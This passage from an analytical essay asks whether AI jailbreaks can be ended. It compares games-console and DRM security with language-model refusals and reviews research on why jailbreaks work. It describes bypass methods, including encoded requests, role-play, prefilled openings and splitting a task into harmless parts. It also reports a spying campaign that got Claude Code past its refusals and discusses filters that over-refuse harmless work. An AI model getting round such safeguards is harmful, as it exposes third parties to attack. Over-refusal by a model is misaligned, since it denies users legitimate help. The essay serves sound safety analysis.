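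The earlier USB device had exposed a different mistake. It took over only the operating system that runs games and left the hypervisor and the security processor intact. Those extra layers added little protection against piracy because neither checked whether a game was a copy, so pirates didn't need to break them. In fail0verflow's words, an attacker could "break 20% of the security" and still do everything Sony wanted to prevent.

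### Whether removing Linux provoked the attack

*Playstation 3 Hacking* (Steil, 2010) argues that Sony provoked the hack by removing Linux from the console. Steil compared about a dozen locked devices and concluded that hackers had nearly always wanted to run Linux or their own programs, with piracy as a side effect. The PlayStation 3 was hacked about four years after its release but only 12 months after Sony removed Linux, the same time the Xbox 360 lasted. The hacking group fail0verflow also gave the removal as its motive, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*.

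Steil's 12 months are weaker evidence than they look, because he counts from the removal of OtherOS, which assumes that nobody was seriously trying to hack the console before then. Several readers commented under his essay that piracy was the real motive, and he accepts that it seems to have been a key motive for the USB device. Letting users run other software can also help attackers. George Hotz broke into the console's hypervisor in January 2010, and one reader points out that he used OtherOS to do it.

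The outlet may still have mattered, because the few owners who cared about it included hackers. Most owners had no interest in unofficial software. fail0verflow's own program for running it on Nintendo's Wii had about a million users, out of 73 million consoles sold. But Sony had annoyed the people most able to break its console.

### The Nintendo Switch and its boot ROM

The Nintendo Switch's security failed because of code that Nintendo didn't write. In April 2018 the researcher Kate Temkin published a flaw in the boot ROM of the console's Nvidia processor (The Register, *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one*, 2018). A memory error in the chip's USB recovery mode, which is meant for repairing a device that won't start, let an attacker run code before the security checks took effect.

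fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* explains that Nintendo could correct the boot ROM only during manufacture. HotHardware's *Every Nintendo Switch Now Hackable Thanks To An Unpatchable NVIDIA Tegra Exploit* put the number already shipped at around 15 million, all of them vulnerable. Nintendo later sold consoles with a factory correction, but this did nothing for the old ones. It could still try to detect hacked consoles and ban them from online play, as Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018) noted.

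The Xbox One's boot ROM flaw is as permanent as the Switch's, but it is far less useful to an ordinary owner because exploiting it requires delicate work on each console's hardware. The Switch attack required a USB connection and software that anyone could copy.

### Why one copy was enough for music and film

Music and film companies had a harder problem, because once one person had removed the copy protection, others could share the copy without having to remove it themselves. In 1999 programmers released DeCSS, a tool that removed the encryption from DVDs. One person could use it on a disc and share the film with people who didn't need the tool to watch it.

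Peter Biddle and three colleagues at Microsoft set out the general argument in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002). They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share copies, from lending discs to file-sharing networks. They made three assumptions: some users will always be able to get a copyable version of any popular work, users will copy works if they can and want to, and fast connections link users. If all three hold, copy protection has to stop the most skilled person in the world as well as the average customer, because anyone who breaks it can supply everyone else.

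They concluded that sellers should compete with the darknet on convenience and price, and that stronger protection could drive customers away. By 2009 the major record labels had accepted part of this argument and were letting Apple sell songs without copy protection.

### Whether legal streaming reduced piracy

The economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel found in *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage* (2015) that Spotify, as a legal outlet, displaced both music piracy and paid downloads. They estimated that the gains and losses to the industry roughly cancelled out.

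In an earlier case, piracy rose after a seller took a legal option away. The American broadcaster NBC withdrew its shows from Apple's iTunes store in December 2007. Brett Danaher and colleagues, in *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (2010), compared piracy of NBC's shows with piracy of other networks' shows and found that the withdrawal increased piracy of NBC's by about 11%. Piracy fell by less when NBC returned the following September, and that fall was too small to distinguish from chance. Some viewers may have learned to pirate and seen no reason to stop.

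Piracy has since risen again. MUSO, a company that tracks it, counted about 130 billion visits to piracy sites in 2020 and 216 billion in 2024. These figures need care because MUSO sells anti-piracy services and a visit isn't the same as a copied film. Much of the traffic goes to sites for comics and other publications, and little of it to music. The usual explanation for film and television is that studios split their shows among many subscriptions and raised prices. Music's small share fits this explanation, since one subscription still covers almost all music, but MUSO's totals can't prove it.

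### Four conditions for a lasting lock

Together with the iPhone, these cases suggest four conditions under which a lock lasts. A handful of products is too few to show how much each condition matters, especially because the strongest locks met several at once.

1. **One maker controls the whole system.** Apple designs the iPhone's chips and software together, and Microsoft had a custom chip made for the Xbox One. Nintendo depended on Nvidia's boot code, and film studios had to let their discs play on other companies' machines. The developer of a chatbot has this control too, unless it lets people download the model.

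2. **The maker can repair flaws exactly.** Sony could not take back a leaked key, and Nintendo could not rewrite a chip it had already sold. Being able to repair a flaw isn't enough if there are always more: Nintendo released nine updates for the Wii in about three years, eight of them mostly to close security holes, and hackers still got back in.

3. **A single break does not serve everyone.** An attack on the Xbox One has to be repeated on each console, and an iPhone jailbreak works only on certain models and versions. A copied film works for anyone. With a chatbot, people can pass on both the prompt that worked and the answer it produced.

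4. **Legitimate users have another way to get what they want.** Developer Mode and Spotify both gave people an alternative to breaking the lock, and Sony and NBC ran into trouble after taking one away. This works best when the maker can serve those users without also helping the people it most wants to keep out. Microsoft could do that because hobbyists wanted to run their own programs and pirates wanted retail games. It would have been much harder if both groups had wanted the same thing.

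## The view that giving users more control removes the need

Altman's claim about demand holds only if most people who jailbreak language models want something that the developer could safely let them have, as Xbox hobbyists did.

Such people were easy to find in 2023, because ChatGPT refused many things that a library would provide. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, reports that it declined to explain how to pick a lock, which plenty of people do as a hobby. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used a jailbreak to make it predict the winner of a college basketball tournament. Alex Albert, a computer science student who ran a website of jailbreaks, used them for imitations of Ernest Hemingway. ChatGPT would write those without a jailbreak, but Albert thought the jailbroken ones were closer to Hemingway's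 concise style.

The case for more control is that people like these would have no reason to jailbreak a model that gave adults what they ask for whenever the answer would harm nobody. The only people still trying would be the few who want help with something harmful, and the developer could watch that small group more closely. Attackers might also find it harder to get a working jailbreak. Hobbyists wrote and published many of the early prompts, which anyone could copy, so if hobbyists lose interest, attackers will have to write more of their own. Altman didn't mention this effect, but it strengthens his view.

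### Whether adults should decide what their tools do

Another argument for giving users more control is moral, and it doesn't depend on whether jailbreaking declines. An adult can buy a kitchen knife or a chemistry textbook without explaining why, and can type anything into a word processor. If a language model is a tool like these, a company that makes it refuse lawful requests is imposing its own morals on everyone who uses it.

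Albert argued for something close to this in a 2023 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service*. He wanted firm limits on things that are already illegal, such as killing people or making drugs, and much more user control over the rest. He also thought training a model to refuse made it duller and less capable, and he meant his jailbreaks partly as a protest against that. He cited Altman's interview with Fridman, so his agreement with Altman isn't independent support.

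OpenAI now accepts much of this argument. In announcing a revision of the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, it wrote that AI should let people explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that if OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. One of OpenAI's examples is a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company, which the model should write without lecturing the user on ethics.

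The comparison with a knife works less well when the harm falls on someone else. A hardware shop sells knives to anyone, but we would expect a shop assistant to stop helping a customer who asked which knife was best for stabbing his neighbour. A model that answers questions and writes working code is closer to the shop assistant than to the knife. So the freedom argument is a good reason to answer questions about lockpicking and tobacco, but a poor one for helping with an attack on other people.

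### Who jailbreaks, and why

Albert told The Cognitive Revolution that he got into jailbreaking because it was fun. He compared a successful prompt to unlocking the next level of a video game when he spoke to Metz. Jenna Burrell, of the research group Data & Society, described most of what she saw as "playful hacker behavior". Albert also mentioned users with practical aims, who wanted medical or legal advice from the model because a doctor or lawyer would charge them for it.

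*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied a much larger group. It collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Users had labelled 1,405 of these, about 9%, as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared only one. Another 28 accounts kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days and wrote nine each on average. Jailbreaking looks like a hobby that many people try once and a few enthusiasts keep up.

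The study by Shen and colleagues doesn't show what people used the prompts for. The researchers tested them on their own set of forbidden questions, based on OpenAI's usage policy, so they measured only what a jailbreak could unlock. Their list of forbidden topics does give Altman some support, however. It includes malware and hate speech, but the jailbreaks worked best on legal opinions, pornography and political lobbying, all of which adults can lawfully seek elsewhere.

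Even a record of people's requests wouldn't show why they made them. Albert got ChatGPT to give directions for building weapons, but there is no sign he wanted a weapon. A hobbyist who wants to prove that a jailbreak works will ask for something the model should refuse, so his request can look the same as an attacker's.

Other researchers have recruited people to write jailbreaks. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied how 92 people with varied expertise did so. Because the researchers assigned the task, a study like this can show how people write jailbreaks, but not how many would have wanted to on their own.

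Some people's aims are clearly harmful. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had got into a small number of them. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at a few key decisions. The attackers got past Claude's refusals by posing as a legitimate security firm testing its own defences and dividing the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. A setting for tone or adult content would not have stopped them, because they wanted to break into other people's computers.

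None of this evidence shows how many jailbreakers are like Albert and how many are like these spies. Public collections of prompts leave out people who keep good techniques secret, as serious attackers have good reason to do. Journalists can interview only people who are willing to talk, and Anthropic can report only the campaigns it detects. The proportion also depends on whether we count people or requests, since a single automated campaign can send more requests than thousands of hobbyists. If we count people, most jailbreakers are probably harmless, but nobody has shown this.

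### The controls that users have now

Users have more control than they did in 2023. In ChatGPT, they can write custom instructions, which are preferences that apply to every conversation. Companies that build products on a model can also set its behaviour, as the supermarket did when it told its cooking assistant not to discuss desserts.

OpenAI's Model Spec determines how far these settings reach. It gives each rule and instruction a level of authority, and a model should follow the higher one when two conflict. Neither users nor companies can override the few hard rules at the top, which forbid help with things like catastrophic harm, direct physical harm and breaking the law. Defaults rank below these rules and apply until someone asks for something else. The model is polite by default, for example, but a user who asks for a brutal joke about himself should get one. Hints from the conversation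 can change the model's tone and style, but it should stop being objective only if the user explicitly asks.

According to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec bans only sexual content involving minors outright. It restricts dangerous information and sensitive personal data, but lets the model work on such material, for instance by translating it, if the user supplies it. It allows other sensitive content, including erotica, in appropriate contexts.

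These rules would satisfy nearly everyone in Metz's article if the models followed them, but OpenAI admits that its models don't yet follow the document completely, partly because training can't cover every situation. Users may still run into refusals that the rules don't call for, and some will look for a jailbreak.

### What happened to ChatGPT's adult mode

Erotica should have been one of the easier cases for Altman's view. Many adults want it, it is legal in most countries, and OpenAI said it wanted to allow it. In October 2025 Altman announced an adult mode for ChatGPT, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults", and planned to release it that December.

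OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's adult-content option twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the option still had no launch date.

One reason was that OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to reverse this for legal material alone. When the engineers trained models on sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. Advisers also worried that users would become emotionally attached to the chatbot, and some investors thought the likely profit was too small to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation.

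OpenAI also couldn't reliably tell who was an adult. The Next Web puts the error rate of the company's age-prediction system at about 10%. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. The figures may differ because the first seems to count mistakes in both directions. The Decoder mentions 100 million underage users a week, so a 12% error rate would let about 12 million of them into adult mode.

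More control was thus much harder to provide than Altman's remark suggested, even for something OpenAI was willing to allow, because when its engineers loosened one refusal, others loosened too. Apple, by contrast, could add a notification centre to the iPhone without making the phone more likely to do something illegal.

### Requests that defenders and attackers share

Cybersecurity is even harder, because defenders and attackers often need the same help. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories and treats each differently.

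| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filter is meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a water supply, sending stolen data out of a network | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in, turning a flaw into a working exploit | Block everything until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
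| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing malware to see how it works | Allow; any block is a mistake |

Prohibited use includes some work that defenders do regularly, but Anthropic blocks it because attackers gain far more from it. In high-risk dual use, the gains are closer to equal. A security firm that a bank has hired to break into its network needs the same exploit as a criminal. The two cases differ only in who is asking and whether the bank agreed, and the request doesn't show either.

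Microsoft's Developer Mode for the Xbox gave users more control without helping pirates. Anthropic has no equivalent for exploits. If it offered a switch that allowed exploit development, attackers would turn it on too.

Users could have more control over low-risk work, but the safety margin is the main obstacle. The margin catches more harmful requests and also protects against jailbreaks, because a technique that fools the filter only slightly gets the user something that was probably harmless.

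But the margin also gives harmless users a reason to jailbreak. A programmer who can't get Fable 5 to find an ordinary bug is in the same position as Riedl with his basketball prediction. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were minor. It had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, people were jailbreaking Fable 5 to do things that Anthropic itself considered very unlikely to be harmful. Anthropic responded with a new filter that blocked the technique but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The filter therefore probably increased the demand for other jailbreaks.

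The boundaries between the categories can move as other tools improve. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. Once those models can find a flaw too, finding it counts as low-risk work, and Anthropic can allow it without giving attackers anything new.

### Why a good filter still blocks mostly harmless requests

Harmful requests are so rare that even an accurate filter makes most of its blocks by mistake. Suppose that a model receives 10 million requests and 100 of them are harmful. The filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks only 0.5% of the rest. The results are:

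- harmful requests blocked: 99% of 100 = 99
- harmless requests blocked: 0.5% of 9,999,900 = about 50,000

The filter blocks about 505 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops, so about 0.2% of the requests it blocks are harmful. A filter with a tenth as many false positives would still block 5,000 harmless requests, about 50 for each harmful one.

These numbers are invented, but we can use them to test the demand claim. Suppose each request comes from a different person, one in 100 of the people whom the filter wrongly blocks looks for a jailbreak, and all 99 attackers do. That makes about 500 harmless jailbreakers and 99 harmful ones. If the developer removed every false positive, about five in six jailbreakers would disappear. Altman would be right that there was much less need for jailbreaking, but the same 99 attackers would still be trying.

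Whether 50,000 false positives are worth it depends on what the 99 attackers wanted. If they wanted malware they could download elsewhere, blocking them achieved very little. If one of them would otherwise have made a biological weapon, most people would put up with a lot of annoyance to stop him.

### What developers have measured

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that the safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It acknowledged that harmless requests sometimes triggered them but didn't say how often. Because a session can contain many requests, a low rate of wrongful blocks per request can affect a much larger share of sessions. If a filter wrongly blocked 0.5% of requests at random, about 4.9% of ten-request sessions would have at least one block.

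An average also hides who gets blocked. A novelist may never notice the filter, but at launch Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model, so a biologist mostly got the weaker model's answers. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the safeguards also interfered with independent tests of the model. Testing without the safeguards measures a version that the public can't use, but scores obtained with them may be out of date as soon as Anthropic adjusts the filter. The Batch wants testers to report how much of a model's ability its users receive.

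Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had at first blocked almost all biology so that people using the model for other things could have it weeks or months sooner. Anthropic then rewrote the rules that define what the filter should catch, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the filter on new examples. In its own tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model after these changes. People can now ask Fable 5 to explain a lab result or a symptom, and doctors can use it for more of their work.

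If a similar change removed 85% of the false positives in the worked example, 7,500 would remain, about 75 for each harmful request. Anthropic's 85% covers all redirected requests, including any the filter was right to stop, so it isn't quite the same measure. Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches harmful requests, but doesn't say how many it misses. Without that number, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better filter and how much from a smaller safety margin.

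Either way, the revision is good evidence for part of Altman's view. Users got much more of what they wanted within two months because Anthropic separated the requests to allow from those to refuse more carefully. But Fable 5 still won't help with virology, toxicology or the design of molecules, so professional biologists can't use it for research or drug development. In those fields, the same knowledge can be used to treat people or to kill them. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom, and making a live vaccine means growing the germ that causes the disease.

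### Where user control stops working

A developer can give users control when the only question is what they prefer. This covers tone, style, swearing, political argument and, if the developer can keep children out, erotica. The developer's original refusals protected its reputation or reflected a guess about what most people would like, and a user who chooses differently harms no one else.

A developer can't give users control over a refusal that exists to stop them. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists harmful instructions as a separate risk from mistakes the model makes in carrying out a task. Clearer settings can help a model interpret its user's requests correctly, but that makes things worse if the user is an attacker.

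Altman seems to have recognised this, since he promised users control only within broad bounds. His claim is therefore quite plausible for requests inside those bounds, but it doesn't apply to requests outside them. Those include the requests that matter most for safety, and also many requests from legitimate work in security and biology that look just like them.

### Checking who is asking

Supporters of more control reasonably reply that if a bank's security tester and a criminal send the same request, the developer can check who is asking. This verified access could satisfy many of the people whom the filter now refuses.

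The trusted partners who can use Mythos 5 without Fable 5's cyber safeguards belong to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for people who defend important software. Anthropic also planned to give some biologists a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones. Separating the fields limits the damage if someone misuses a verified account. Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program with looser biology limits for professionals. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is a similar programme for security work.

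Verification would have helped against the spies of November 2025, whose story depended on a false claim to work for a security firm. Claude could not check this claim, but a programme that asked for proof might have turned them away. Verification makes the group of possible attackers much smaller, though a well-funded state could still set up a front company, steal a customer's password or recruit an employee. It also confirms only who someone is and where they work, not what they will do with the answer.

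It also burdens honest users. ChatGPT's age check is a mild example. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *كيف يتنبأ «ChatGPT» بعمر المستخدم ويُفعّل تجربة المراهقين؟*, OpenAI estimates age from what users discuss and when they use the service, among other signals. An adult mistaken for a teenager may have to send a live selfie, a government ID or both to an outside company, Persona. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI never receives them. Even so, some adults would rather not show their passport to have a private conversation, and may find a jailbreak less intrusive.

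The age estimate can also miss teenagers. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users* describes a test by Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's safety online. Using accounts registered to adults, its testers sent 982 prompts that suggested the user was a teenager, including some that gave the user's age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but didn't move the accounts to the version for teenagers. A developer that can't act on an age the user has stated will struggle to confirm that a user is an honest virologist.

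With the most capable models, even people who never asked for special access lose privacy. Anthropic keeps data for 30 days from everyone who uses Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including business customers who reach the models through another company. It promises not to train new models on this data and to log every time an employee looks at it. A law firm with confidential files might still prefer a model whose developer keeps no data.

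Restricting access can also exclude people with good reasons to use a model. Large companies and universities can prove who they are fairly easily, but an independent researcher, a student or a small hospital in a poor country may not be able to. When the government lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5 in June 2026, some American organisations got the model back first, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for the other partners at home and abroad. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic of Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 who thinks concentrating such abilities in a few hands slows science and is bad for humanity on balance.

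Exclusion could also reduce the number of future defenders. A teenager who wanted to teach herself security today, as many of the best iPhone hackers once did, would have no employer to vouch for her. Under verified access, the model would still refuse to teach her, so she would have a reason to jailbreak it that verified professionals would not.

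## The view that the weakness is inherent in language models

Even with generous settings and verified access, a developer will keep refusing some requests, and some people will keep making them. Ending jailbreaks for those requests depends on how reliably the model refuses them. Many researchers doubt that refusals can be made reliable enough, because they attribute jailbreaks to the way language models work, and there may be no particular mistake for a developer to correct.

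"Inherent" can mean that jailbreaks come from the way developers currently train models, which they could change. It can also mean that any language model can be jailbroken, however it is trained. Most of the experiments support only the first claim. The second depends on mathematical arguments published in 2023 and 2025.

### Helpfulness and refusal pull against each other

Developers train a chatbot first to continue text from a huge collection of writing, then to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that an attacker can set these goals against each other by wording a request so that refusing it conflicts with the other two. They called this problem competing objectives.

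Some of these attacks add a harmless-looking instruction about the form of the answer. The model has learned to follow harmless instructions, and once an answer has started in the requested form, a refusal would be an odd way to continue it. To test this explanation, the researchers changed the instruction so that a refusal would no longer be awkward, and GPT-4 stopped giving the forbidden answers.

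Making the model bigger doesn't remove the conflict, because the conflict comes from the goals that the developer sets. Wei and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's published method for training InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, penalised the model for moving too far from its original predictions, even during safety training. They suggested that developers might have to build human values into the first stage of training instead of adding them at the end. If that worked, it would show that the conflict was a fault of one training method.

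### Refusal training covers less than the model understands

Wei and colleagues' other explanation, which they called mismatched generalization, is that a model can handle many kinds of request that its refusal training didn't cover. The first stage of training covers many languages, codes and formats. Refusal training uses much less data, most of it in ordinary language. If the supermarket's assistant learned to refuse requests about desserts only in English, it might still understand and answer one in Welsh.

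This gap can be wider in a more capable model. When the researchers wrote forbidden requests in a standard text encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them. GPT-4 understood them and answered some that it refused in plain English.

They tested attacks based on both explanations on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 forbidden requests from the two companies' red-teaming. For every request, at least one attack worked on each model. On a larger set of 317 requests, at least one attack worked for 96% of requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success and did not grade its accuracy, so the figures are a better measure of how often refusals failed than of how much help an attacker would have got.

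Claude v1.3 also showed the limits of retraining at the time. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed, including some that worked on GPT-4. But the training also made Claude refuse even a harmless request when it came inside one of the role-play prompts, and it did not stop other classes of attack.

These models are more than three years old, but researchers still use the same two explanations. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as a prominent hypothesis but says the exact reasons for the failures are "insufficiently understood". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for mismatched generalization, from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist one at a time. Combinations were also the most effective attacks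 in 2023. They are a problem for developers because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly. With 20 known techniques, there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training had mostly changed only the first few tokens. The rest of an answer was safe if it began with an apology, but if it began with agreement, the model often went on to give the forbidden content.

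The researchers tested this on 330 harmful instructions with small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-2 and Google's Gemma. The safety-trained Llama-2 opened with one of two stock refusals 96% of the time. The original Llama-2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions. The researchers then supplied the opening words of a refusal for the original model to continue. With the most effective opening, the share of harmful answers fell to 2%, so in this test a few words had nearly the same effect as safety training.

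Conversely, when the researchers gave the safety-trained models the first few tokens of a harmful answer to continue, the share of harmful answers rose from almost none to more than half.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to what the training rewards. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to commit a burglary and then change their minds, so the training data contains few examples of stopping halfway. In the later stage, developers score answers the model itself has written. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one.

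This cause looks the easiest to repair. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that began harmfully and then turned into refusals, and it resisted several common attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead trained models in stages and measured how strongly training discouraged each token of an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded, the average score across three models rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The models also resisted attacks that supply the opening of the answer better than before.

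A model may also hold information that its refusals don't yet use. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal activity partway through harmful answers and found that the signs of harm became clearer as the answer went on. These signs were clearest when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A developer could therefore check for harm in the middle of an answer as well as at the start. Shallow refusals are better evidence that early safety training was crude than that language models can't be made safe.

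### Instructions and data in one stream of text

An iPhone treats a photo or a text message as data, and would run it as a program only because of a flaw in the software. Language models don't separate data from instructions in this way. The system prompt, the user's request, a pasted web page and the model's own earlier replies all form one stream of text, and any part of it can affect the next word.

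The mixing of instructions and data in a single stream is the main explanation for prompt injection. It explains jailbreaks less well, because the user is supposed to give instructions and the model must decline only some of them. Even if instructions and data were perfectly separated, the supermarket's assistant would still have to work out whether a user asking for sweet egg sauce wants custard.

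### Wolf and colleagues on a mixture of good and bad behaviour

The best known formal argument starts from the variety of text that models learn from. Some of the people who wrote it were polite and others vicious, and a model can continue either kind. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore treat a model as a mixture:

P = *a* × P(bad) + (1 − *a*) × P(good)

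Here P is the probability that the model gives to any piece of text. P(bad) describes the part of the model that behaves badly, and P(good) describes the rest. The weight of the bad part before anyone types a prompt is *a*, which safety training makes small.

A prompt changes the weights. If the bad part was more likely than the good part to have produced the words of the prompt, the bad part gains weight:

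odds of bad behaviour after the prompt = *a* / (1 − *a*) × (probability of the prompt under P(bad) / probability of the prompt under P(good))

Suppose *a* is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds of bad behaviour by *e*, about 2.72. Fourteen sentences multiply the odds by about 1.2 million, which makes bad behaviour slightly more likely than good.

The argument needs three premises:

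1. The bad part has some weight, however small.
2. The bad part behaves badly whatever text comes before.
3. The two parts stay different however long the text gets, so that sentences typical of the bad part keep raising its odds. The average gain per sentence, measured as a natural logarithm, is always more than some fixed number β.

It follows that some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad part. The theorem also gives a sufficient length for that prompt, in sentences:

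(1/β) × (ln(1/*a*) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The scale for behaviour runs from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and ε is how close the model's score has to come to that of its bad part. Multiplying the odds by *e* means that β is 1, so the 14 sentences in the example come from the first term alone. The other two terms add about four sentences if ε is 0.1, because the theorem requires the bad part to dominate, which takes more than even odds.

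| Starting weight of the bad part (*a*) | Sentences to reach even odds (β = 1) | Sentences in the exact theorem (β = 1, ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 7 | 11 |
| One in a million | 14 | 18 |
| One in a billion | 21 | 25 |
| One in a trillion | 28 | 32 |

A developer who makes bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only about seven sentences to the prompt an attacker needs. Generating 1,000 answers and showing the user only the best behaved helps just as little, since it also adds about seven sentences. If the developer adds a system prompt telling the model to behave, the attacker's prompt must grow in proportion to the length of the system prompt. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies become part of the text it continues and make good behaviour more likely again, so the attacker has to write more to offset them.

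Wolf and colleagues also tested the idea on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They couldn't extract its bad part, so they trained a copy to behave badly as a stand-in. When they fed the copy's sentences to the ordinary chat model, it began to behave badly after about three sentences. Adding the standard system prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

The experiment makes the theory more believable, but it is far from being a practical jailbreak. The researchers tested "agreeableness" and hostility to immigration, which a model can express in a single sentence. The theorem covers only the next sentence, while a working cyberattack takes many correct steps. They also needed a copy of the model that they could retrain, which an attacker can't get if the model runs only on its developer's servers.

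The theorem depends most on the third premise. Anyone can describe a model as a mixture, but the good and bad parts might become harder to tell apart as a text gets longer, and then each new sentence would shift the odds less. The theorem also assumes that the model always answers, so it doesn't cover a separate filter that can withhold the answer.

The researchers found one hint that safety training might partly defeat itself. Their estimate of β was about five times higher for the safety-trained Llama 2 than for the original. Training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, so a shorter prompt can bring it out. They tested only two behaviours and presented this explanation as a conjecture.

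### Glukhov and colleagues on harmful tasks in harmless parts

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter around a model can perfectly fix the weakness Wolf describes. The most practical reason it gives is that a user can split a forbidden task into permitted parts.

A customer who wants a custard tart could ask the cooking assistant how to make quiche pastry in one conversation, how to thicken milk with eggs in another, and how long to bake an open pie in a third. Each answer is about savoury food, and the filter cannot detect that the same person will combine them. The group that used Claude Code for spying in 2025 divided up its work in much this way.

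Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt and describe an extreme version, in which a filter allows only the answers "yes" and "no". A user could still have the model turn a forbidden text into ones and zeros and report one digit per conversation. This shows that a bypass exists, but a page of 2,000 characters, at eight digits each, would take 16,000 conversations, and a developer that monitors its accounts would have plenty of time to notice.

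The method also requires the user to know how the parts fit together, a limit that Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who has never seen a custard tart wouldn't know which three questions to ask. Splitting a task therefore helps experts more than beginners, unless the model also supplies the plan.

They add a proof about answers in code, which uses these premises:

1. If an answer is forbidden, a coded version of it is forbidden too, provided that the user can decode it.
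2. The model can apply any code that the user describes.
3. The filter checks only the answer and doesn't know which code the user has in mind.

Any innocent-looking answer could then be a forbidden one in code, so a consistent filter would have to block everything or allow everything.

The proof is valid, but it sets a standard that no real filter needs to meet. A recipe for onion soup could in principle be a coded design for a weapon, but it is almost certainly just a recipe, and a filter can act on that probability. Many filters also check the request, where the user has to describe the code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't apply to a filter that checks both the request and the response.

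Glukhov and colleagues' last argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given behaviour, except in trivial cases. A filter therefore can't always judge correctly whether a program written by a model is malware. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, but see it as a sign of how hard the problem is and point to the long struggle to detect computer viruses.

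They don't conclude that defence is hopeless. They write that computer security often manages "unsolvable" problems by controlling who has access and monitoring what users do. Language model developers now use both methods.

### Ball and colleagues on filters weaker than the model they guard

Filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect, because running a second large model on every request would be expensive. Wei and colleagues had already warned that a weak filter would miss anything only the stronger model could understand, and argued that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a similar limitation in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*.

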